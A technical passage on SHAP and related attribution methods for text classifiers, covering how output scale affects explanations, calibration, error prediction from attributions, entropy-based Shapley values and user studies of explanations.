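An error of 0.07 looks good, but BERT was nearly always very confident, so always guessing the average would do almost as well. For the balanced columns, Atanasova and colleagues repeated low-confidence examples when fitting the regression until every level of confidence was equally common. Shapley sampling then clearly beat random scores, but it was still wrong by 12 to 17 percentage points on average. (The paper doesn't give separate random baselines for each network, so those columns are only a rough yardstick.)

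With two classes, the signed differences summed over all tokens equal exactly how far the gap between the two outputs has moved from its base value, so it makes sense that the explanations carried some information about confidence. The remaining error was surprisingly large. Sampling can't be the cause, because the contributions in every order already sum to the right total. The most likely reason is the base value, which can differ from text to text and was not an input to the regression. With three classes, the way the differences were summarised may also have lost information. A simple sum of magnitudes would presumably have done worse, but this wasn't tested.

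Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, compared total Integrated Gradients attribution with probability for four BERT-type models. When the task was to pick the right summary of a legal precedent from five options, two of the models had the same average probability, 0.764, but average attribution sums of −0.62 and −1.35. On a simpler task, recognising sentences that overrule earlier decisions, the models' average probabilities ranged only from 0.948 to 0.981, while average attribution sums ranged from 0.54 to 1.84.

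As with SHAP, models with the same probability can have different sums because their baseline outputs differ. The sum also depends on which class is being explained. In one of Belew's examples, a model correctly predicted "overruling" with a probability of 0.99, and the attributions summed to 5.48. In another, it made the same prediction with the same probability but was wrong, and the sum was −2.75. Belew explains that the calculation takes the label as an input. If the label was the correct one, as seems likely, the second sum is negative because it explains the class that the model rejected, so nobody could use the sum to catch an error without already knowing the right answer.

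The sign of an attribution follows the model's answer in a similar way in *TRACE* (2026), a study of models that answer yes-or-no questions about sound recordings. For questions about the order of events, the net attribution on the relevant event was as follows:

| Correct answer | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.166 | −0.026 |
| no | −0.051 | +0.112 |

The attribution is negative when the model wrongly answers "no" and positive when it wrongly answers "yes", so its sign reflects the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The sign was less consistent on other kinds of question. Attributions were somewhat larger for correct answers. *TRACE* also warns that a model can give the correct event a large attribution that supports the wrong answer.

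### Confident predictions with small values

Classifiers of tabular data can be confident even when their SHAP values are small. Hwang and colleagues suggested that small values explain why some confident predictions about borrowers had unstable rankings. We should expect small values if most borrowers repay their loans, because the base value is then already close to "no serious payment problems" and a confident prediction for an ordinary borrower requires little change from it.

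Uncertain predictions may instead have less certain explanations. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each feature a range of possible SHAP values rather than a single number. For random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, the ranges tended to be wider when the margin between the top two classes was small. But a wide range is different from a large value. For example, a range from −0.1 to 0.1 is wider than one from 2.00 to 2.05, even though its values are smaller.

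Dhara and Sheth propose that explanations can help moderators by exposing a toxicity classifier's uncertainty. Their examples can't show this, because they include only confident predictions. In one, the classifier called a comment harmless with a probability of 0.997. The largest Integrated Gradients values were 0.221 for "away" and 0.195 for "war", and it would be hard to guess from these that the classifier was almost certain.

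### Taking the absolute value after adding up

A classifier can get a useful confidence score from signed contributions if it sums them before taking the absolute value. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) does this with a classifier that computes a sum s for each text and uses the sign of s to decide whether a language model wrote it. Contributions in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so |s| measures the text's distance from the decision boundary. The study then sorts validation texts into bins by |s| and uses the accuracy in each bin as the confidence for new texts with a similar |s|. This also calibrates the confidence, provided that the new texts resemble the validation texts.

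In most software, the classifier's probability is available anyway, and people seem to use it. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), participants judged whether a model's alerts were correct, before and after seeing SHAP values, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. They said that, apart from the data about each case, they relied mainly on the model's confidence score. The paper calls this potentially alarming because raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated.

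## How the output scale changes the explanation

Whoever runs SHAP has to choose whether to divide a probability, the log-odds, or a network's raw score for a class among the words. Log-odds of 4 and a probability of 98% describe the same prediction, but the SHAP values computed from them can rank the words differently.

A SHAP value of 0.4 is large for a probability, because the values for one text can't sum to more than 1, but small in log-odds, which have no upper limit. Magnitudes on different scales therefore can't be compared, and a sentence coloured by SHAP value often doesn't show which scale the software used. According to the SHAP documentation, the library's KernelSHAP explainer by default attributes whatever output the user's own code returns, so that code determines the scale.

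### One review on four scales

Take the earlier classifier whose log-odds of "positive" are −2, plus 4 for "superb" and plus 1 for "fun", and a review that contains both words. These are four exact explanations of its prediction:

| | Log-odds | Log-odds of the average probability | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.555 | 0.5 |
| superb | 2.000 | 2.363 | 0.352 | 0.5 |
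| fun | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Output | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.953 | 1 |

The second column is what the library's "logit" option produces. SHAP averages the probabilities over the reference texts first and converts the result to log-odds afterwards. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that this can differ from averaging the log-odds, using a case where the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. (When the software masks tokens and produces a single text per group of words, there is nothing to average, and the first two columns coincide.)

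The last column gives the SHAP values for the yes-or-no decision, which *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) treats as a third possible output besides log-odds and probability. This classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains "superb", so "fun" has a SHAP value of zero.

Shrinking all the log-odds values by the same factor until they sum to the change in probability gives different values from computing Shapley values for the probability directly. The rescaled values would be 0.318 for "superb" and 0.080 for "fun". Rescaling keeps the ranking of words within one text, but it can change the ranking of their averages over many texts, because the factor is smaller for confident predictions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rescaled the log-odds values of a decision-tree model and found that this changed the order of the most important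 features over a whole dataset.

### Saturation

Delaunay illustrates saturation with a text in which two cues support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Across the decision boundary, the same 1.7 drop in log-odds would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

If each cue always adds 1.7 to the log-odds, the log-odds without either cue are 1.1, a probability of 0.750. Each cue has a SHAP value of 1.7 in log-odds. In probability, the first cue added contributes 0.192 and the second 0.046, so each cue's SHAP value is the average, 0.12. Deleting either cue from the full text would lower the probability by only 0.046. SHAP is less vulnerable to saturation than single-word deletion because it also counts each cue's effect when the other is missing.

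On the probability scale, stronger evidence can get less credit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example with two inputs that add to the log-odds, starting from 0. If the first input adds 50 and the second adds nothing, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the first input gets credit for the whole increase of about 0.5. If both add 100, the probability again rises to almost 1, but they share the credit equally, so the first input gets only about 0.25 despite adding twice as much to the log-odds as before.

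The ranking can also reverse. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses an invented model whose log-odds rise by 1 if feature A is above zero, which happens in about half of the cases, and by 100 if feature B is unusually high, which happens in about 6%. In the example explained, neither condition holds:

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | −0.506 | −0.113 |
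| Feature B | −6.0 | −0.027 |

In log-odds, B matters far more than A because it could have raised the output for this example by 100 but did not. In probability, A matters more because the gain from B is rare and could never exceed 0.5 for this example.

The same page describes log-odds as the natural unit for adding up evidence, and recommends probability for people who only care about changes in percentage. Moving from 98% to 99.99% adds about 2 percentage points but 5.3 units of log-odds, while moving from 50% to 60% adds 10 percentage points but only 0.4 units.

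### Words that raise every class

Raw class scores have a different problem, which comes from the formula for the softmax. If z stands for the scores, then

p(class c) = e^(z of class c) / Σ e^(z of class k), summed over all classes k

If a word adds 3 to every class's score, the softmax's numerator and denominator are both multiplied by e³, so no probability changes, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows. But the word gets a SHAP value of 3 for each class, so it looks like strong evidence in an explanation of any one class.

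Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting each word's average contribution over all the classes. Here is an invented example in which a network sends customers' messages to one of three departments:

| Word | Billing | Technical | Other | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| refund | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1, −1 |
| today | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1, 1, −2 |

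In the raw scores for billing, "today" ranks first and even "please" seems to matter. After the correction, "refund" ranks first. The difference between two classes' columns is also useful, because the difference between their scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. "Refund" adds 3 to billing's lead over technical, and "today" adds nothing.

With two classes, the corrected values are exactly half the SHAP values in log-odds, so two correct explanations of the same network can differ by a factor of two depending only on which values are used.

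### An audit of models that return only probabilities

Delaunay tested whether the choice between probability and log-odds matters in practice, using a typed decision model. This new kind of text classifier takes a text and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. Almeida (2026) presented the first one, from the company TypeSafe AI, in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*.

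The audit covers seven open-weight models, with 421 million to 27 billion parameters, and uses multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Each test set has 300 texts. The sets include sentence pairs from e-SNLI, harder ones from HANS, invented emergency-room notes, and routine medical notes with planted rules. Delaunay put each question in a separate request because asking two at once changed 15.2% of the multiple-choice answers of one model, Nimble-9B. A SHAP explanation of such a model could therefore also depend on what else the user asked.

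These models' internal scores aren't available, so Delaunay calculated log-odds from the probability of the predicted answer, after limiting it to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. This keeps the log-odds between −9.21 and 9.21. When there are three answers, the log-odds are for the predicted answer against the other two combined. KernelSHAP used the same 512 masked texts for both scales, so the second explanation required no further runs of the model.

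The first comparison measured comprehensiveness, the drop in a model's output after the top-ranked words are removed, on 60 e-SNLI pairs and 40 emergency notes. Across six models, SHAP rankings computed from probability were ahead by 0.001 to 0.014 when the drop was measured in probability, and those computed from log-odds were ahead by about 1% when it was measured in log-odds. None of these differences was statistically significant. Both kinds of ranking clearly beat single-word deletion.

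The averages hide some larger differences between tasks. These are the results for Tev1-0.8B, one of the two smallest models:

| Task | Drop in probability: SHAP on probability | SHAP on log-odds | Drop in log-odds: SHAP on probability | SHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three answers | 0.658 | 0.664 | 4.709 | 4.927 |
| e-SNLI, yes or no | 0.563 | 0.497 | 4.992 | 4.806 |
| Emergency notes, three answers | 0.453 | 0.446 | 2.868 | 2.811 |
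| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.445 | 2.462 | 2.681 |

Log-odds did better on the yes-or-no question about emergency notes, where probabilities were saturated. They did worse on the yes-or-no question about e-SNLI, where probabilities were less saturated, even when the drop was measured in log-odds. Delaunay attributes this to masked texts with probabilities close to zero. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, so near-empty texts can dominate the regression that KernelSHAP fits.

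The smaller differences in the table may be noise. For ten texts with multiple-choice questions, the average correlation between rankings from 512 masked texts and rankings from 1,024 was only 0.84 on the probability scale and 0.86 on the log-odds scale.

### The stroke patient

One emergency note describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. It also mentions his reading glasses, his allergies, and that he came by ambulance because a relative insisted. Tev1-4B gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care. These were the top five words:

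| Rank | Single-word deletion | SHAP on probability | SHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minutes (0.008) | slurred (0.154) | droop (1.091) |
| 2 | droop (0.007) | ambulance (0.146) | slurred (1.071) |
| 3 | glasses (0.005) | sudden (0.128) | sudden (1.013) |
| 4 | arrived (0.005) | emergency (0.124) | ambulance (0.888) |
| 5 | insistence (0.004) | droop (0.105) | emergency (0.834) |

The text contains several signs of stroke, so deleting any single word lowers the probability by less than 0.01, and words such as "glasses" reach the top five when words are deleted one at a time. Both versions of SHAP include "slurred", "sudden" and "droop" in their top five. Delaunay writes that the methods that remove words in groups put these three first, but SHAP on probability ranks "ambulance" second and "droop" fifth.

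Redundancy is a more likely cause of the poor ranking from single-word deletion than saturation, which is Delaunay's explanation. Whichever sign of stroke is deleted, the remaining ones are enough for the prediction. Saturation explains why the drops are so small, but not their order. Every drop starts from the same full text, and a lower probability always means lower log-odds, so single-word deletion gives the same ranking whether the drops are measured in probability or log-odds. SHAP's ranking can change with the scale because it averages many differences that start from different texts.

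The example is also unusually favourable to SHAP. For Tev1-0.8B's correct answers about emergency notes, 55 to 56% of the top words from single-word deletion came from sentences with real clinical signs. The figure was 48 to 49% for SHAP on either scale and about 33% for random words. But this measures plausibility, and single-word deletion did worse than SHAP on the removal tests. "Ambulance" may deserve its high rank if the model uses it.

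### Rules with two triggers

The planted rules allow a stricter test because the right answer is known. In a typical question, the model was instructed to classify a note as needing immediate care if it contained a certain code word, such as "saffron". Other rules required either of two code words, any of three, or both of two. The notes were otherwise routine, with a probability of immediate care below 0.02. Delaunay explained only cases where the model followed the rule.

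Both versions of SHAP found the code words almost every time. The scale affected only the interaction values, which are negative if either word is enough and positive if both are needed. Delaunay calculated these values for the five top-ranked words in each note, and counted a rule as recovered if the values identified the right words and the right kind of rule.

| Rule | Code words found: probability | Log-odds | Rule recovered: probability | Log-odds |
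|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of two | 98.2% | 98.8% | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| any of three | 96.8% | 96.8% | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| both of two | 97.0% | 96.4% | 100% | 91.1% |

For comparison, single-word deletion found only 64.0% of the code words when either of two was enough, and 66.3% when any of three was.

Log-odds did better on the "either" rules and worse on the "both" rule. These differences were statistically significant, but the results for the "either" rules come from only 14 and 9 different notes, each tested on several models.

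With the "either" rules, Tev1-4B gave a probability above 0.95 in 94% of tests. Delaunay argues that this saturation makes the differences between pairs of words so small that the right pair is hard to pick out. With the "both" rule, most masked texts lack at least one code word and have a probability near zero, where log-odds magnify meaningless differences.

This can't be the whole explanation, because log-odds stretch both ends of the probability scale equally. It would also require the models' low probabilities to be more extreme than their high ones, which is plausible for notes about minor sunburn. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model that Delaunay tested for comparison, was just as saturated on the "either" rules but did no better with log-odds. Delaunay also attributes the errors on the "both" rule to the lower limit of 0.0001, but moving the limit to 0.00001 or 0.001 didn't change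 the rankings of single words.

To choose a scale, Delaunay suggests using the four-run test on a pair of words, with the rest of the note deleted. The test got the sign of the interaction right in 98 to 100% of cases. However, it was given the true pair of code words, and finding that pair was the hard part on the probability scale.

Adding interactions helped more than changing the scale when Delaunay asked other models to predict Tev1-0.8B's decisions on 55 notes. Gemma4-31B got 80.0% right with log-odds SHAP values alone and 98.2% when it also had the signs of the interactions, whichever scale the signs came from. Of the other three models, one improved about as much and two hardly improved.

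### A "confidence" field that changed its formula

Typed decision models also return a number labelled "confidence" for multiple-choice answers. Delaunay found that Ollama's software computes it from the class probabilities alone, so it contains no additional information about uncertainty. The formula also changed between versions. With K possible answers, version 0.40.13 used

confidence = 1 + (1 / ln K) × Σ pₖ ln pₖ

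which is 1 if one answer has all the probability and 0 if all answers are equally likely. Version 0.40.16 used

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

For the probabilities 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the first formula gives 0.632 and the second gives 0.844. A program that sends answers with a confidence below 0.8 to a human would have sent this one before a minor software update but not after it.

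The example in Ollama's announcement fits the older formula. It has probabilities of 0.985, 0.012 and 0.003 and a confidence of 0.922, where the newer formula would give 0.978. TypeSafe's own service seems to use the newer formula. An example in *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) has probabilities of 0, 0.51 and 0.49 and a confidence of 0.27, which matches the newer formula (0.265) and not the older one (0.37).

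The confidence field is especially misleading if someone merges classes afterwards. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for "follows", 0.30 for "might be true" and 0.30 for "contradicts". Merging the last two gives "doesn't follow" a probability of 0.60, but the field still holds the 0.10 that the newer formula calculated from the original three. On HANS, where Delaunay merged classes this way, the field separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the merged probability did for all seven models.

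### Overconfidence on HANS

Even the class probability is only as informative as the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. HANS tests this with sentence pairs designed to exploit syntactic shortcuts. For example, "If the lawyer called, the judge left" contains the clause "the lawyer called" but doesn't imply it. A model that labels every clause inside a sentence as implied by it will get such pairs wrong.

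| Model | Calibration error, e-SNLI | Calibration error, HANS | Accuracy, HANS | Accuracy on clause traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 0.052 | 0.178 | 73.7% | 16.3% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.037 | 0.189 | 67.7% | 20.9% |
| d1-3B | 0.071 | 0.064 | 94.3% | 88.4% |
| Tev1-4B | 0.029 | 0.030 | 93.3% | 88.4% |
| Nimble-9B | 0.024 | 0.087 | 89.3% | 73.3% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.069 | 0.075 | 92.3% | 95.3% |
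| Clef-27B | 0.049 | 0.025 | 92.3% | 89.5% |

The two smallest models were reasonably well calibrated on e-SNLI but badly overconfident on HANS. They predicted that the second sentence follows from the first for 76% of the HANS pairs, but it does for only half. Laya-421M had the highest e-SNLI accuracy of all the models, 96.0%, so good results on ordinary text did not prevent overconfidence on HANS.

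Ambiguous questions can also worsen calibration. When Delaunay asked whether a patient needed "immediate care", Tev1-4B output "yes" for every urgent but stable patient, although the intended answer was no. Its accuracy was 66.7% and its calibration error 0.269. Rewording the question to explicitly exclude these patients raised accuracy to 88.7% and lowered calibration error to 0.070.

Temperature scaling reduced Tev1-0.8B's calibration error on HANS from 0.189 to 0.037. Dividing the log-odds by 2 halves every SHAP value in log-odds, but SHAP values in probability don't all shrink equally. For the "superb" and "fun" classifier, "superb" falls from 0.352 to 0.223 but "fun" stays at 0.046, because the less confident classifier is less saturated. Recalibrating a model can therefore change the relative sizes of its words' SHAP values in probability, even though its predicted labels stay the same.

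### Choosing a scale

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) argues for dividing credit on the scale the user cares about. A physician may want to know what affects the probability that a treatment will succeed, and a lender what affects the expected return on a loan. For a text classifier, that suggests the following choices:

| Question | Output to explain |
|---|---|
| Which words moved the probability that someone will act on? | probability |
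| Which words count as evidence in a very confident prediction? | log-odds |
| Why this class and not that one? | difference between the two classes' raw scores |
| Which words decide whether the text crosses a threshold? | the decision, as 0 or 1 |

For rare classes, log-odds can make a word look important when it barely changes the probability, because the base value often corresponds to a probability close to zero. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a fully masked comment a probability of 0.0002. Unmasking "you" raises this to 0.004, and unmasking an insult raises it to 0.95, with or without "you". In log-odds, "you" gets a SHAP value of 1.5, enough to move a probability from 50% to 82%. On the probability scale, its value is only 0.002, because it adds about 0.4 percentage points when the insult is masked and nothing when the insult is present, as it is in the actual comment.

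Both scales use the same model runs, so calculating SHAP values on both takes almost no extra computation. If a word ranks high only in log-odds, the probabilities of the masked texts will show whether its SHAP value comes from changes in probabilities near zero.

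## Using attributions to estimate uncertainty or predict errors

The total size of a text's SHAP values is a poor confidence score, but attributions could contain information about reliability that the model's probability lacks. For example, if attributions show that a model ignored the names in a question, its answer may well be wrong even if the model assigns it a high probability. Researchers have tried to use this information by training a second model on the attributions, applying SHAP to a measure of uncertainty, and showing explanations to people.

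### A second model that predicts errors

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained a second model to predict whether the first model's answer is correct when the first model faces a new kind of text, on which it makes many mistakes. Their main example is RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, a set of questions that the model answers by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. They tested it on SQuAD-Adv, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage; TriviaQA, which uses text from the web; and HotpotQA, where many questions require several steps of reasoning.

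The second model is a random forest. It receives total attributions for different kinds of words, such as proper nouns in the question or verbs in the passage:

F(kind) = Σ φᵢ, summed over all words of that kind

These are signed sums. If the two proper nouns in a question have SHAP values of 0.5 and −0.1, the total for proper nouns in the question is 0.4. Ye and Durrett expected more errors when a model neglects the proper nouns, but they let the random forest learn which totals matter from 500 labelled questions in the new dataset. These are its accuracies at predicting whether RoBERTa was right, averaged over 20 random splits of the data:

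| Information used | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's probability alone | 62.6% | 67.0% | 63.1% |
| Top five probabilities, text lengths and kinds of words | 63.6% | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| The same plus SHAP totals | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.3% |
| The same plus LIME totals | 70.3% | 72.0% | 65.7% |

Accuracy is 2 to 7 points higher with SHAP than with the probability alone. The second row is a fairer comparison because it also uses a trained random forest, but without attributions. Compared with that row, SHAP adds almost 6 points on SQuAD-Adv and less than 1 point on the other two datasets. SQuAD-Adv is artificial and has the same kind of distractor in every passage, so errors caused by the distractor probably leave a recognisable pattern in the attributions.

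The gain on SQuAD-Adv is large enough to be useful if the system may decline to answer. RoBERTa's average F1 score, which measures how well its answers overlap with the correct ones, was calculated for only the quarter of questions it seemed most likely to get right. The score was 72.4 when those questions were chosen using RoBERTa's own probability, 82.9 using the random forest without attributions, and 91.2 using the random forest with SHAP totals.

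Ye and Durrett varied the number of labelled examples only for the LIME version. Its F1 score on SQuAD-Adv, averaged over all the shares of questions that the system might answer, was 78.7 with 100 labelled examples, 82.7 with 300 and 83.9 with 500, compared with 70.9 for the probability alone. But for people who can retrain the original model, doing so is usually a better use of the labels. Training RoBERTa further on the same 500 examples raised this score to 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and to 82.5 on HotpotQA, where the LIME version reached 78.2. The LIME version was slightly better only on TriviaQA (78.7 against 77.6).

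A random forest trained on TriviaQA also helped on HotpotQA, and one trained on HotpotQA helped on TriviaQA, but there was no transfer between SQuAD-Adv and either of them. The patterns that indicate errors therefore depend partly on the data, so a new kind of text may need new labels.

In another of their experiments, SHAP totals added almost nothing to error prediction. They took a RoBERTa classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and applied it to QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The accuracy of predicting its errors was 50.5% with the probability alone and 74.2% with SHAP totals, but 74.0% without any attributions. The classifier was right only about half the time, and with two classes, knowing whether its answer is right amounts to knowing the correct answer, so the random forest had more or less learned the new task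 by itself.

LIME did slightly better than SHAP throughout. Ye and Durrett suggest this is because SHAP gives so much weight to nearly empty texts, which may be meaningless as questions and passages.

### Later attempts

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, used attributions during training instead. Their attributions are attention weights scaled by gradients, not SHAP values. For each pair of training examples in which the network gets example i wrong and example j right, they add a penalty of

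max(0, tᵢ − tⱼ)², where t = confidence × √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

and a₁, a₂ and so on are the attributions of the example's tokens. For BERT, this lowered the expected calibration error from 2.54% to 1.11% on the kind of sentence pairs it was trained on, and from 7.09% to 2.65% on pairs from other sources. Accuracy stayed about the same.

It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the attributions. Since t includes the confidence, the network can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident about the examples it gets wrong, and the main comparison doesn't include a version that penalises confidence alone. The method also rescales the attributions of each text to sum to 1, so the square root measures how concentrated they are, from 0.32 if ten tokens share them equally to 1 if one token has all the attribution. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that large attributions indicate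 confidence.

*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicts a language model's mistakes using the likelihood the model assigns to each word in its input instead of attributions. A logistic regression or small neural network trained on these likelihoods detected errors better than simpler likelihood scores did on every dataset. Likelihoods usually take much less computation than SHAP values.

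*HoT* (2025) asks a language model to highlight the facts it uses from a question, then has a second language model rate each highlight on whether the fact is important and whether the answer repeats it accurately. Low ratings were more than twice as common in incorrect answers (13.8% of highlights) as in correct ones (6.0%). But 73.0% of the highlights in incorrect answers got the highest rating, compared with 79.2% in correct answers, so a top rating is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

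### Dividing up the uncertainty

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's formula but change what it divides. They replace the model's prediction with the entropy of that prediction,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, summed over all classes k

which is 0 if one class has all the probability and highest if every class is equally likely. With two classes, it is 0.693 when each has a probability of 50% and 0.056 when one has 99%.

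In their experiments, v(S) is the prediction's average entropy over possible values of the absent features. The SHAP values then sum to the entropy of this prediction minus the model's average entropy. With token masking, v(S) is the entropy of the prediction for the masked text, and the SHAP values sum to the change in entropy from the fully masked text to the original text. A word with a positive SHAP value makes the prediction less certain.

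Suppose a classifier sends customers' messages to one of three departments, and someone writes "app refund". These are invented outputs:

| Words present | Billing | Technical | Other | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.777 |
| refund | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.540 |
| app | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.040 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.639 |

Averaging over the two orders gives these SHAP values:

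| Word | Probability of billing | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.300 | −0.319 |
| app | 0.000 | 0.181 |
| **Sum** | **0.300** | **−0.138** |

In the ordinary explanation, "app" seems irrelevant because it never changes the probability of billing. The entropy explanation reveals that it makes the classifier less certain, by turning the technical department into a serious alternative. (An ordinary explanation of the technical class would also give "app" a positive value, but people often look only at the predicted class.)

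With only two classes, either class's probability determines the entropy, so a word that changes the entropy must also change the predicted class's probability. But SHAP explanations of the probability and the entropy can still give different impressions. If a single word raises the probability of "toxic" from 10% to 60%, its SHAP value is 0.50 for the probability and 0.35 for the entropy. The word is evidence for the predicted class, but it also makes the classifier less certain.

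Watson and colleagues applied entropy explanations to a neural classifier of film reviews. In one uncertain case, the explanation highlighted the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained", and in another, phrases such as "laughing and crying". These results are sensible, but two reviews chosen for their high entropy only illustrate the method. In a more systematic experiment on four tabular datasets, they added noise to one feature of the test data, and that feature then received large positive or negative attributions. The method could therefore help identify which part of the input has changed since training.

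SHAP explanations of a prediction's entropy don't solve the problem of confident mistakes, because the entropy comes from the model's own probabilities. If the model is wrong and 99% confident, there is hardly any uncertainty to explain. Using several models helps a little, unless they all make the same mistake. Suppose two models both give one of two classes a probability of 50%, or one model gives it 90% and the other 10%. The average is 50% in both cases, with an entropy of 0.693. In the second case, each model's own entropy is 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 comes from their disagreement. Watson and colleagues' method can explain this part, called epistemic uncertainty, separately.

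### Several outputs at once

Some classifiers give a text several labels, and a word can affect how the labels are related. Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being toxic and a 50% chance of being a threat. If the labels are independent, their joint entropy is 1.386 nats. If another word means the comment is either both or neither, the joint entropy falls to 0.693 nats, although each label is as uncertain as before. Separate entropy explanations of the two labels would give that word no credit.

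Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, calculate three sets of SHAP values for a model with several outputs. The first set explains the entropy of each output separately, the second explains the entropy that remains in each output once the earlier ones are known, and the third explains the joint entropy of all the outputs. For each feature, the values in the second set add up to its value in the third. Subtracting a feature's value in the third set from the sum of its values in the first gives its effect on the dependence between outputs.

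In a simulation with four outputs, one feature controlled only the correlation between them. That feature got a value of zero when each output was explained separately, but it had the strongest negative effect on the entropy remaining once the earlier outputs were known. The other experiments forecast bicycle rentals and electricity use, so the method is still untested on text.

### Ranges instead of single values

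*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* estimates how uncertain the attributions themselves are for decision trees, by adding a few hypothetical training examples of unknown class. A tree sorts cases into groups called leaves. If n of the N training examples in a leaf belong to a class, the tree gives that class a probability of n/N there. With m extra examples, the probability could be anywhere from n/(N + m), if none of them belong to the class, to (n + m)/(N + m), if all of them do. For a leaf where 20 of the 60 examples belong to the class, one extra example gives a range of 0.328 to 0.344.

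SHAP values are weighted sums of these leaf probabilities, so the ranges carry over to them. The user chooses the total number of extra examples, and the method finds the worst way to distribute them among the leaves. With two extra examples, one patient in a diabetes dataset had these ranges for the three most important features, ignoring the sign:

| Feature | SHAP magnitude | Range |
|---|---|---|
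| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both clearly matter more than age. This presents the explanation better than a strict ranking would.

On all four datasets, random forests tended to give wider ranges to less certain predictions. The correlation between a case's margin and the average width of its ranges was between −0.46 and −0.74. The features with wide ranges were also mostly those whose SHAP values varied when the researchers retrained the forest on random resamples of the data (correlations of 0.80 to 0.92). These correlations were weaker for single trees (0.36 to 0.57).

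A range can be narrow even when the prediction is wrong or the model is unsure. The width of a leaf's range is m/(N + m), where N is the number of training examples in the leaf and m is the number of extra examples, so the classes of the training examples don't affect it. With two extra examples, a leaf with 500 of its 1,000 examples in one class has a range of 0.499 to 0.501, and a leaf with 990 in that class has a range of 0.988 to 0.990. The ranges are equally narrow, although the first leaf predicts no better than chance. The method also keeps the structure of the trees fixed and never uses the correct label of the case it explains. If the training labels are wrong or the new case is unlike the training data, the model can make a mistake and the explanation can still have a narrow range.

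### How people react to explanations

People could notice errors that no formula detects by seeing that a model relied on the wrong words, but user studies suggest that they often don't. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, and others saw each feature's importance as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written description.

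When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Overall, the AI's help raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%. People with no experience of AI who saw the written descriptions switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the descriptions persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad.

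Compared with no explanation, bar charts multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and written descriptions by 6.5, while highlights had no significant effect. Spillner and colleagues describe these figures as how many times "as likely" people were to switch, but they are odds ratios. If 30% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 4.9 raises that to 68%, not 147%. The estimates are also very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 21.7 for written descriptions. The comparison is confounded too, because the bar charts and descriptions came from a second round with a different AI. That round used SHAP, whereas in the first round the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and worked out feature importances to match.

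Many participants barely read the explanations. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases, and 87% of those tested missed an instruction hidden in one. That instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people may read more carefully when they have a reason to.

People can trust a model even if the basis for its predictions is indefensible. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged a model that predicted academic success from race and gender alone, ignoring available information such as grades. They agreed with most of its predictions, and only a minority called it unfair or biased. Adding uninformative explanatory material made them less likely to notice the bias or ask for more information. But most people also agreed with the model when they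 had seen little more than eight of its predictions, so explanations weren't the only cause of misplaced trust.

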